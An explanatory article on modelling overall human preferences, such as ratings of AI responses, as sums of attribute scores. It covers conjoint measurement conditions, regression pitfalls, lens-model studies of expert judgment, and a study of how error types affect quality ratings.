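# Explaining overall human preferences by scores on separate attributes

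## What it means to explain one overall judgment by scores on several attributes

People who evaluate AI responses usually give one overall judgment, also called a holistic judgment, without splitting it into parts. For example, a rater might score a chatbot's answer 4 out of 5, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. AI developers collect large numbers of these judgments to rank language models and to train reward models, which predict what people will prefer. Developers then use those predictions to train chatbots.

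An overall judgment of a response doesn't include the reasons for it. People may have preferred a response because it was more accurate, longer, or just more assertive. To find out why, researchers score each response on separate attributes such as correctness, verbosity, assertiveness and safety, then look for a formula that turns these scores into the overall judgment. The formula nearly always adds up a contribution from each attribute, and the response with the higher total should get the higher rating or win the comparison.

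Adding up attribute scores assumes that each attribute affects people's overall judgment independently of the others, which could be wrong. In a sum, an assertive tone adds as much to a wrong answer as to a right one, but a reader might enjoy confidence in a correct answer and resent it in a mistaken one. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another.

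Outside AI, psychologists have fitted weighted sums to the judgments of clinicians and managers for decades, and decision theorists worked out in the 1960s the conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) lists university admissions, medical diagnosis, hotel ratings and academic peer review as other settings where evaluators combine several criteria into one verdict.

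### Judgments and attribute scores

Overall judgments come as ratings or as pairwise choices. A rating gives a single response a number, so an analyst can compare responses to different prompts. But people use scales differently, and one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A pairwise choice avoids that problem because the same person looks at both responses. However, it doesn't show how much better the chosen response was, or anything the two responses have in common, such as whether both were excellent or both dreadful.

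Attribute scores can come from human raters, from a language model, or from a program that measures the text.

Human ratings are closest to what people perceive, but they are slow and expensive to collect. The same person often supplies the overall judgment too, which causes a problem described below. A large language model (LLM) can label thousands of responses on dozens of properties at little cost, but human readers may disagree with its labels about whether a response is "confident" or "warm". Measurements such as word count or the number of bullet points are exact and repeatable, but they are text proxies, which are stand-ins for attributes that people perceive. For example, a 400-word response may be verbose if the request was for a capital city and terse if it was for a business plan.

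### The formulas

The linear model is the simplest. Let $y_i$ be the overall rating of response $i$ and $x_{ij}$ its score on attribute $j$. Then

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_n x_{in} + \varepsilon_i$$

where each weight $\beta_j$ is the number of rating points that one more unit of attribute $j$ brings, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the sum misses.

An additive model replaces each fixed weight by a curve:

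$$y_i = \beta_0 + f_1(x_{i1}) + \dots + f_n(x_{in}) + \varepsilon_i$$

Length might help up to 300 words and hurt after that. An additive model can express this but a linear model cannot, so preferences can be additive without being linear. Kitch and Shah cite a study of kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues, in which 10 of 20 participants applied thresholds or other non-linear transformations. A threshold on one attribute is also compatible with an additive model but not a linear one.

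To let attributes interact, analysts usually include product terms. With two attributes,

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \gamma x_{i1} x_{i2} + \varepsilon_i$$

One more unit of attribute 2 now adds $\beta_2 + \gamma x_{i1}$ points, an amount that depends on attribute 1. The additive model is the special case $\gamma = 0$.

For choices, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a strength $s$ and sets the log-odds that A beats B equal to the difference in strengths. If strength is a weighted sum of attribute scores, then

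$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B = \sum_j \beta_j (x_{Aj} - x_{Bj})$$

This is a logistic regression on attribute differences. If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, A wins about 73% of the time, and if it exceeds B's by 2, A wins about 88% of the time. Anything the two responses share, including the prompt and the person judging, cancels out, so it can affect the choice only by changing the weights.

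Because of this cancellation, the model must predict the same odds for a pair of wrong answers and a pair of right answers if A is more assertive by the same amount in each. For example, both pairs might have a difference of zero on correctness and one on assertiveness. To allow for an interaction, an analyst has to compute the product $x_1 x_2$ for each response and then take the difference between the two products. Multiplying the two attribute differences instead would give zero for both pairs.

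### Two worked examples

Suppose correctness and assertiveness each take the value 0 or 1. That gives four kinds of response, which two imaginary raters score as follows.

| Response | (correct, assertive) | Bonus case | Reversal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hesitant | (0,0) | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong and assertive | (0,1) | 2 | 1 |
| Right and hesitant | (1,0) | 3 | 3 |
| Right and assertive | (1,1) | 5 | 4 |

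In the bonus case, assertiveness adds one point to a wrong answer and two points to a right one. The interaction contrast is the difference between those effects, $(5-3)-(2-1) = 1$. It would be zero in an exactly additive table.

The least-squares additive fit, with the four cells weighted equally, is 0.75 + 2.5 × correct + 1.5 × assertive. It is off by a quarter of a point in every cell. The squared errors sum to 0.25, and the total squared variation around the mean is 8.75, so R-squared, the share of variation that the model accounts for, is 1 − 0.25/8.75, or about 0.97. Anyone who looked only at R-squared would conclude that the additive model was nearly perfect.

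The interaction in this table comes only from the spacing of the scores. Changing the top score from 5 to 4 preserves the rater's ranking of the four responses and makes the table exactly additive, with two points for correctness and one for assertiveness. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, frame the whole problem as whether some order-preserving rescaling of the outcome removes the interaction.

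In the reversal case, no order-preserving rescaling of the scores makes an additive model fit. Assertiveness lowers the score of a wrong answer from 2 to 1 and raises that of a right answer from 3 to 4. An additive model gives assertiveness a single contribution, which would have to be negative to rank the wrong answers correctly and positive to rank the right ones correctly. Rescaling can change the size of these effects but not their sign.

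Even so, an additive model fits the reversal case fairly well. The best fit is 1.5 + 2 × correct, with an R-squared of 0.80, and a sum with a small positive weight on assertiveness puts five of the six possible pairs of responses in the right order. But because the best fit gives assertiveness a weight of exactly zero, a researcher might report that raters do not care about it, when in fact it moves the score of every response by a full point.

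The weight of zero depends on the mix of responses. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong answers are assertive, the rest are hesitant, and a share $p$ of all answers is correct. The fitted weight on assertiveness is then $2p - 1$. For the same rater, it is +0.8 in a dataset where 90% of the answers are correct and −0.6 in one where 20% are correct.

### What additivity requires of preferences

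Preferential independence distinguishes these cases. A set of attributes is preferentially independent if the ranking of their levels stays the same whatever fixed values the other attributes take. In the reversal case, assertiveness fails this condition because people prefer hesitant wrong answers to assertive ones, but assertive right answers to hesitant ones. Correctness meets it because people prefer right answers to wrong ones at either level of assertiveness. One attribute can therefore be independent of another without the reverse being true, and an additive representation requires independence in both directions.

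Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, give a more everyday example of a violation. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no sum of a wine score and a main-course score can represent their preferences among meals.

Mutual preferential independence requires every subset of the attributes to pass the check, so with more than two attributes it is not enough to check each one separately. A rater might always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and short answers to long ones, yet rank a short wrong answer above a long right one when the tone is playful and below it when the tone is formal. Each attribute passes on its own, but the trade-off between correctness and length depends on tone. Bouyssou and Pirlot call the one-at-a-time condition weak independence and note that it does not imply mutual preferential independence.

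When at least three attributes matter to the person and preferences are continuous, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent (Smith and Dyer, *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, 2021). The result goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). The value function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so the relative sizes of the attributes' contributions are meaningful.

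Explaining a judgment by two attributes requires further conditions. In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey gave axioms for additive conjoint measurement. The distinctive axiom is double cancellation, which concerns three levels $a, b, c$ of one attribute and three levels $p, q, r$ of the other. If a person likes $(a,q)$ at least as much as $(b,p)$, and $(b,r)$ at least as much as $(c,q)$, then the person must like $(a,r)$ at least as much as $(c,p)$. Additive scores imply this because each preference is then an inequality between sums, and adding the two inequalities cancels the terms for $b$ and $q$.

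Luce and Tukey's approach also assumes that the attributes are rich enough to measure against each other. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare this to measuring a rod by laying copies of a short stick end to end. We choose a small improvement on attribute 1 and find the improvement on attribute 2 that exactly compensates for it. Starting from there, we find the next improvement of equal worth, and so on, until attribute 2 is marked off in units of the improvement on attribute 1. This requires that an exact match always exists (the solvability assumption) and that a finite number of steps can cover any distance (the Archimedean assumption).

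Ratings of AI responses rarely satisfy solvability, because attribute scores are either whole numbers from 1 to 5 or yes/no labels, with no values in between. Christophe Gonzales, who studied how far the assumption can be relaxed, notes that the standard theorems exclude applications with discrete variables. On a finite grid, additivity still requires preferential independence and double cancellation, but Perline and colleagues warn that a table of data can pass both checks without being additive. The weights are also no longer unique. In the relabelled bonus case, giving two points for correctness and one for assertiveness reproduces the rater's ranking of the four responses, and so does giving ten points for correctness and one for assertiveness.

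A failure of independence may come from a poor choice of attributes, and Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors explain nearly all such failures this way. The reversal case partly supports this view. We can replace assertiveness with a new attribute, "match", which equals 1 when a right answer is assertive or a wrong answer is hesitant, and 0 otherwise. The scores are then exactly 1 + 2 × correct + 1 × match, with no interaction left. Whether scores are additive therefore always depends on the list of attributes. But nobody can score "match" without first knowing whether the answer is correct, so the new attribute contains the interaction and is no longer a separate property of the text.

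### Gambles, strength of preference and mere order

The conditions so far concern which response a person prefers. Decision theorists also study choices between gambles, where expressing utility as a sum requires a stricter condition. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence as indifference between special pairs of gambles and showed that this makes utility additive. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of the field's standard textbook, call this condition additive independence, meaning that a person's preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, taken one attribute at a time.

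Suppose that, in the bonus case, one coin toss yields a response that is either right and assertive or wrong and hesitant, and another yields one that is either right and hesitant or wrong and assertive. Both tosses offer an even chance of a right response and an even chance of an assertive one, so a person whose preferences satisfy additive independence is indifferent between them. If the scores in the bonus case are utilities, the first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the person prefers the first and additive independence fails. If the top score is relabelled 4, both tosses average 2.5 and the person is indifferent. The relabelling doesn't change any choice between individual responses.

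Additive independence is a strong demand, and decision analysts often assume something milder. An attribute is utility independent if preferences among gambles on that attribute alone do not depend on the fixed levels of the rest. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, shows that this implies preferential independence but that the converse can fail. If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, then by a theorem in Keeney (1975), *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, utility is either additive or multiplicative. With all utilities scaled from 0 to 1, that amounts to

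$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\,u_1 u_2$$

which is the model with a product term again. It reduces to a sum when $k_1 + k_2 = 1$. Put the bonus case on a scale from 0 to 1 and $k_1$ is 0.5, $k_2$ is 0.25, and the product has a coefficient of 0.25.

Strength of preference, the idea that one improvement can be bigger than another, falls between mere order and preferences over gambles. Smith and Dyer argue that analysts rely on it far more than they admit. For a sum to represent strengths as well as order, at least one attribute must satisfy difference independence, which means that an improvement on it is worth the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. Their example is a person who values a life at $q \times \sqrt{l} \times u(c)$, where $q$ is quality of health, $l$ is years lived and $u(c)$ depends on consumption. These preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence,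 and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But better health is worth more in a long life than in a short one, so difference independence fails.

Suppose an analyst asks this person what level of health lies halfway between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6. In the correct additive representation the halfway point is about 0.45, and the analyst can find it only through trade-offs against another attribute. An analyst who builds scores from the natural answers and adds them up can rank the options wrongly, even though a correct additive representation exists. Adding up raw attribute ratings of AI responses carries the same risk.

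Ratings and choices of AI responses mostly test the ordinal version of additivity. Raters do not choose between gambles over responses, so their judgments don't test additive independence. A five-point scale guarantees only that 5 is better than 4 and 4 better than 3. An ordinary regression on the scores also assumes that the steps are equal, and the interaction in the bonus case exists only under that assumption. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina as saying that he would respond to a request to compare strengths of preference "by asking what it meant".

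A 90% win rate suggests a larger gap than a 60% one, so choice frequencies give more than an order. But turning the rates into distances requires a further assumption about how the strength of a preference affects choice rates. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve. Perline and colleagues discuss Rasch's closely related model of test scores, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are a person's ability plus an item's easiness. They observe that conjoint measurement theory does not specify which increasing transformation to use, and psychometricians have also used the normal curve. A small interaction on the log-odds scale may therefore disappear on another scale. A reversal remains whichever curve is used, as when most people prefer the hesitant version of a wrong answer but the assertive version of a right one.

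### What distorts the regressions

Four problems can spoil a regression of overall judgments on attribute scores even when the model has the right form.

Halo effects arise when a rater's general impression influences the ratings of separate attributes. Someone who likes a response rates it higher on correctness, coherence and everything else. The regression then partly predicts the overall judgment from itself. In an extreme case, suppose that no attribute has any influence on the overall judgment, and that each of five attribute ratings is the overall impression plus independent noise with the same variance as the impression. The five ratings together still give an R-squared of 5/6, or 0.83. Halo effects can also hide interactions between attributes, because the general impression already includes them. The attribute ratings then reflect them too, and a plain sum of the ratings captures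 them. Having different people supply the attribute scores and the overall judgments removes the most direct way for a rater's general impression to affect both. An LLM that labels attributes may also show halo effects.

Collinearity is correlation between attributes so strong that the regression cannot reliably estimate their separate weights. For example, detailed answers are long, and careful answers tend to be both correct and coherent. When two attributes correlate at $r$, the sampling variance of each weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. The weights may then vary widely from sample to sample, or even change sign, while their sum barely changes. Predictions stay good as long as new responses show the same correlation, but they can be badly wrong once someone trains a model to write long answers without detail.

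Unreliable attribute ratings cause attenuation, the shrinking of an estimated effect because of noise in the score. If half the variance of a score is noise, its weight in a one-attribute regression falls to half the true value. With several correlated attributes, noise in one score can also distort the weights on the others. Suppose only correctness matters, with a true weight of 1, and that length correlates with correctness at 0.6 but has no effect of its own. A program counts words without error, while half the variance in the correctness ratings is noise. With both attributes in units of their true standard deviation, the regression gives correctness a weight of 0.39 and length a weight of 0.37. Length gets this weight because it helps predict the part of correctness that the noisy ratings miss. Studies that compare weights on exact text proxies with weights on human or LLM labels of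 subtler properties should therefore be read with caution.

Measurement error attenuates interactions more than it attenuates the effects of single attributes. If two uncorrelated attribute scores each have a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 30% of their variance is measurement error, the product of the mean-centred scores has a reliability of only 0.49. If a study finds no interaction, its attribute scores may have been too noisy to reveal one.

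An attribute that hardly varies will also look unimportant. Suppose a safety failure lowers a response's rating by three points but occurs in only 2% of responses. It accounts for less of the variance in ratings than a one-point property that half the responses have (about 0.18 against 0.25). If the sample contains no failures, the analyst cannot estimate their weight at all. Estimating an interaction requires responses that combine the attributes, and these are rarer. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong and 10% are hesitant, and the two are unrelated, the analyst can expect five answers that are both. Any estimate of whether hesitation makes a wrong answer more acceptable would depend on those five.

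### Three questions to keep apart

Analysts test how well the sum predicts by measuring its accuracy on new cases. For choices, the usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of judgments that the model gets right among those kept out of the fitting. A fair assessment compares this accuracy with the highest achievable accuracy as well as with a baseline, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, and no formula can predict that disagreement. Good prediction is enough for some purposes, but the reversal case shows that it can prove little about the structure of the judgment.

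Weights such as 0.4 on correctness and 0.2 on length are meaningful if they reflect what people care about. Collinearity, attenuation and lack of variation can all make the weights meaningless even when the model predicts extremely well. An interaction can too, because the fitted weight is then an average over the mix of responses in the dataset. Kitch and Shah prove that when preferences are more complex than a linear model allows and the sample is unbalanced, a researcher can conclude that one criterion matters more than another when the reverse is true.

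The hardest question to answer is whether the judgment is really additive. Answering it requires comparing the additive model with one that can represent non-additive judgments, such as a model with product terms or an isotonic regression, which assumes only that a better attribute score never lowers the overall one. The most direct evidence against additivity is a reversal, in which people like a change in one attribute when a second attribute is at one level but dislike the same change when the second is at a different level.

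Kitch and Shah prove that some preference functions never fall as any criterion improves, yet linear models, additive models and additive models with interaction terms all estimate them as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. These functions are worst cases constructed for the proof, and nobody has shown that ordinary raters' preferences resemble them. However, researchers seldom check the assumption of linearity. In a 2025 survey by Jones and colleagues, which Kitch and Shah cite, only 15 of 83 biomedical papers that used linear models checked it directly.

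Perline and colleagues' analysis of parole records shows why a single measure of overall fit is not enough to establish that attributes combine additively. They fitted Rasch's additive model to nine yes/no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had finished school or had a history of drug use. The overall fit was, if anything, too good, and only one of the nine items fitted poorly. But when they grouped the prisoners by total score, the contributions of six items differed between groups, whereas additivity requires them to be the same.

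## Linear models of clinical and managerial judgment

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later US Vice-President, suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists began doing the same for clinicians in 1955, according to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). An expert gives an overall judgment of each of many cases, such as patients, job applicants or firms, based on the same few numbers about each. These numbers, called cues, serve as attribute scores. A researcher regresses the judgments on the cues and treats the weights as the expert's policy, so the method became known as policy capturing.

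The experts usually receive the cue values instead of supplying them, which avoids the halo effects that arise when one rater provides both.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called linear models of judgment paramorphic, meaning that a weighted sum can reproduce an expert's judgments even if the expert never computes one.

### The lens model

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond with bringing the lens model of his teacher, Egon Brunswik, to clinical judgment. The model applies whenever a person infers something unknown from the available cues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, give the examples of forecasters predicting tomorrow's weather and personnel staff rating job candidates. The cues sit in the middle, like a lens, with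 the judgment on one side and the criterion, the true state of affairs, on the other. A researcher regresses the judgment and the criterion separately on the same cues and compares the two regressions.

Hammond and two colleagues worked out in 1964 how a judge's accuracy depends on these regressions, and L. R. Tucker soon put the result in its usual form:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

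- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- $R_e$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion, or how well a linear model can predict the truth.
- $R_s$ is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments, or how well a linear model can predict the judge.
- $G$, called matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two linear models. It is high when the judge's weights resemble the correct ones.
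- $C$ is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained.

The first term is the accuracy that comes from using the cues linearly. The second is the accuracy that comes from everything else, which may be curved effects, interactions or information that the researcher left out. When people rate how much they like something, they have no outside fact to match, so the only parts of the model that remain are their own weights and $R_s$. This is usually true of ratings of AI responses, to which researchers have also applied the lens model.

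### Models that predict better than the expert

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, applied the equation to the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged 861 psychiatric patients, all diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic, from 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns across the scores (configural information), so a weighted sum should have done badly.

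For 25 of the 29 clinicians, a linear model of their own ratings matched the diagnoses better than the ratings did. The result largely held when Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest. In that test, the models were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons.

The lens model equation shows why. For the typical clinician, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The linear term is about 0.24 and the nonlinear term about 0.05, which together come close to the actual accuracy of 0.28. A model of the clinician applies the same weights with perfect consistency, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the nonlinear term vanishes, leaving 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The consistency adds 0.07, which more than offsets the 0.05 lost with the nonlinear term. Replacing experts with models of themselves is called bootstrapping.

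Bootstrapping therefore doesn't require the clinicians to think additively. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings, which removes much of the noise, the average was slightly more accurate than the linear model fitted to it (0.35 against 0.33), and $C$ rose to 0.13. The clinicians apparently shared some valid nonlinear judgment that the linear model did not capture, although $C$ does not separate interactions from curved effects of single scores.

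The scale of the cues can matter as much as the choice of model. Libby (1976) asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found that 77% of the officers did better than their linear models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

### Equal and random weights

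If bootstrapping works because the model captures an expert's wisdom, then the expert's weights should do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974. They standardised the cues, gave each weight the sign that common sense suggested, and drew its size at random, making 10,000 models for each of five tasks. They also tried weighting all the cues equally. Dawes reports these average correlations with the criterion:

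| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

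Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better than both. The fourth row's comparison with judges is shaky because it is based on only 23 students.

Dawes calls models with such weights improper, because nobody chose the weights to fit the criterion. The models succeed because different positive weights give very similar totals. The totals $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, and at 0.93 when $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5. A model that gives $X$ twice the weight of $Y$ may predict nearly as well as one that does the reverse.

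Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with survival time, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict it.

### Why a sum fits judgments that are not sums

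The ellipses in the last row of the table come from an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), who set the true values themselves. Each ellipse had a score $i$ for size, $j$ for eccentricity and $k$ for greyness, and its true value was $ij + jk + ik$. Every term in this formula is a product of two scores, yet an equally weighted sum of the three scores correlated with the true values at 0.97.

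We can reproduce that figure. Two of the properties had six levels and one had five, giving 180 combinations. If the levels are numbered from 1 upwards, the best linear model explains 94.5% of the variance, a correlation of 0.97, and the interactions explain the other 5.5%. Each extra unit of size adds $j + k$ to the value. This amount varies but is always positive, so a sum can represent most of the effect of size as an average effect. If we instead number the levels symmetrically around zero, the same formula gives size a positive effect in some ellipses and a negative one in others, and the linear model explains none of the variance.

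According to Dawes, linear models work well when the cues are conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on each cue predicts a higher value of the criterion whatever the other cues are. This is close to Bouyssou and Pirlot's weak independence, which is not enough for additivity. In the models Dawes reviewed in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, researchers helped to meet his condition by coding or recoding the predictors so that each had a monotonic relationship to the criterion.

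Positive correlation between cues makes a sum fit even better. If a manager judges applicants only by the weaker of two test scores, no sum can represent the rule exactly, because raising one score matters only if the other is higher. But the rule differs from an average only when an applicant's two scores differ, and correlated tests produce few applicants with very different scores. For normally distributed scores with equal means and variances, a linear model explains 73% of the variance in the manager's judgments if the tests are uncorrelated and 94% if they correlate at 0.7.

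Noise hides much of the remaining difference. Measurement error makes a sharp threshold look like a gradual slope, because it moves some cases across the threshold in each direction. Judges are also inconsistent. Goldberg notes that, for many clinical tasks, a linear model predicts judges about as well as their reliability allows, which leaves little consistent variation for an interaction to explain.

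An R-squared of 0.94 is therefore weak evidence that a judgment is additive, since both the ellipse formula and the imaginary manager produce it.

### Radiologists, stockbrokers and interactions

In 1968, Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer looked for interactions directly. Nine radiologists judged how likely gastric ulcers were to be malignant from seven signs visible on X-rays. The researchers used analysis of variance to separate the average effect of each sign (its main effect) from the effects of particular combinations (interactions). *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that in many instances the radiologists' use of one sign depended on the others, but these interactions had only a slight overall influence, and a linear combination of signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

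Slovic then ran a similar test on two stockbrokers, with more detailed results. Broker A chose 11 factors that he considered sufficient for recommending a stock, such as dividend yield, profit margins and trading volume. Slovic gave each factor two levels. Covering every combination would have required 2,048 imaginary companies, so he used a balanced selection of 128. With this design, main effects and pairwise interactions can be separated if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Both brokers rated every company on a nine-point scale from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy.

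Main effects explained about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and significant interactions another 7%, compared with 80% and 5% for Broker B. Slovic argued that these percentages make interactions look less important than they are. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so it exaggerates the gap between large effects and small ones. For Broker A, a company's near-term prospects moved the average rating by 2.17 points, and his largest interaction was 0.48 points. The interaction was 22% as large but explained only 5% as much variance. When Slovic added the sizes of the significant effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B.

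Some of these interactions may be flukes. Eleven factors form 55 pairs, so two or three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the study had only two participants. But two interactions appeared in almost identical form in both brokers' ratings, even though those ratings correlated at only 0.32.

One of the shared interactions was between trading volume and the support trend, the direction of a line through recent low points in the stock's price. The effects that Slovic lists imply that rising volume raised Broker A's rating by about a quarter of a point when the support trend was up and lowered it by about half a point when the trend was down. For Broker B, the gain was about 0.7 and the loss about 0.2. On average, volume had no significant effect on either broker's ratings and explained at most 0.3% of the variance. As in the reversal case with assertive answers, an additive analysis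 would have classed volume as irrelevant, although both brokers used it.

Many financial analysts had already described this kind of thinking when they said that nobody can interpret a price change without knowing the volume of sales. When Slovic showed him the pattern, Broker A explained that a stock falling on low volume is strong because its owners are confident enough to keep it, whereas a fall on high volume means that everyone is selling. He gave this explanation afterwards, so it could be a rationalisation, but the ratings agree with what analysts already claimed to do.

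### What experts know about their own weights

Experts' descriptions of how they weigh cues are less reliable. In a 1971 review of the research, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that judges often overestimated how much weight they gave to minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

In Slovic's study, each broker divided 100 points among the 11 factors to show how much he thought each had influenced him. Both brokers' points differed greatly from the shares of variance. But Broker A's points were very close to an index based on the unsquared sizes of the effects, including interactions, while Broker B's were less accurate. Some of the apparent lack of insight may therefore come from comparing people's weights with a statistic that magnifies the major cues.

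Leaving out interactions can also make experts look less self-aware than they are. Five of the 11 factors that Broker A had picked as important had no significant main effect on his ratings, but four of those five took part in significant interactions. The fifth, the number of shares outstanding, had no detectable influence.

### Five decades of lens model studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a draft meta-analysis, combined lens model results from 78 papers. These covered almost 320,000 individual judgments in 259 task environments (particular sets of cues and criteria). The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

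In the draft, average achievement was 0.55, matching was 0.81, and linear predictability was 0.79 for the criterion and 0.80 for the judges ($R_s$). Models of the judges had an estimated accuracy of 0.64, so replacing judges with their models (bootstrapping) usually improved accuracy. An $R_s$ of 0.80 means that a linear model explains roughly 64% of the variance in a judge's ratings. The other 36% includes the effects of the judge's inconsistency, missing cues, and any nonlinear relationships or interactions between cues.

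If judges often combined cues non-additively, linear models should fit their judgments better when the cues are correlated, as with the manager who uses the weaker score. Karelaia and Hogarth found that correlation between cues had no significant effect on $R_s$ after controlling for the number of cues and the predictability of the environment. This is slight evidence for additive judgment, although differences in consistency between studies could easily hide the effect. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier meta-analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error.

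The average value of $C$ was only 0.05, but this is weak evidence that judges rarely combine cues in nonlinear ways. Many experimental papers did not report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero for those. It averaged 0.17 in environments with expert judges and 0.03 in those with novices. More importantly, $C$ is positive only when the judge's departures from a linear model match those of the criterion. If the criterion is a weighted sum plus random noise, a judge who relies heavily on interactions between cues will still have a $C$ of about zero.

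## Ten error types, assertiveness and overall quality ratings

Goldberg's clinicians and Slovic's stockbrokers received their cues as numbers on a sheet. Raters of AI responses have to find the cues in the text, and some cues, such as factual accuracy, take work to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how well people do this and how this affects their overall ratings. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. This early study used models of that time, so its error rates no longer apply to current chatbots, but its findings about raters may hold for longer.

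### One group for errors, another for quality

Hosking and colleagues wanted a minimum set of requirements that would apply to any task. They started from the reasons that raters in an earlier study had given for their scores and dropped the most subjective ones. They also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation and on what users of commercial chatbots care about. This gave ten error types:

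- **Harmful:** the response is unsafe or likely to cause offence.
- **Fluency:** it contains grammar or spelling mistakes.
- **Scope:** it gives opinions as if it came from a person, or offers to do things a chatbot cannot do.
- **Repetition:** it repeats items or phrases.
- **Refusal:** it turns down a reasonable request.
- **Formatting:** it ignores the format or length that the prompt asked for.
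- **Relevance:** it goes off topic.
- **Factuality:** it makes false statements, whatever the prompt said.
- **Inconsistency:** it misrepresents information in the prompt.
- **Contradiction:** it contradicts itself.

The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were the reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each error type as present or absent. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The two groups produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

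Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another rate overall quality, because looking for errors changes how people rate quality. The group marking errors also gave overall scores, and these correlated more strongly with nearly every error type than the other group's scores did. Using only the first group would have made the error types seem to explain quality ratings better than they do.

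Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement. Refusals are easy to spot, but checking facts means looking things up, which the annotators who marked errors were told to do using Wikipedia or Google.

### Why a weight can be zero

To see which errors mattered, Hosking and colleagues fitted a Lasso regression of the quality ratings on the error marks. A Lasso is a linear model with a penalty on the size of the weights. In the form that common software uses, it minimises

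$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ contains error $j$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\alpha$, here 0.01, shrinks every weight and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero.

Six of the ten error types received some weight. Refusal lowered the ratings most, while factuality and inconsistency mattered much less. The weights barely changed when Hosking and colleagues left out each error type in turn, so collinearity does not seem to be a serious problem.

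Harmfulness and fluency got no weight, but these errors were rare, so this doesn't show that raters were indifferent to them. Hosking and colleagues report that the error types without weight occurred in under 1% of outputs, but their rates for each model imply about three harmful responses among the 900 and about ten with language mistakes, slightly over 1%.

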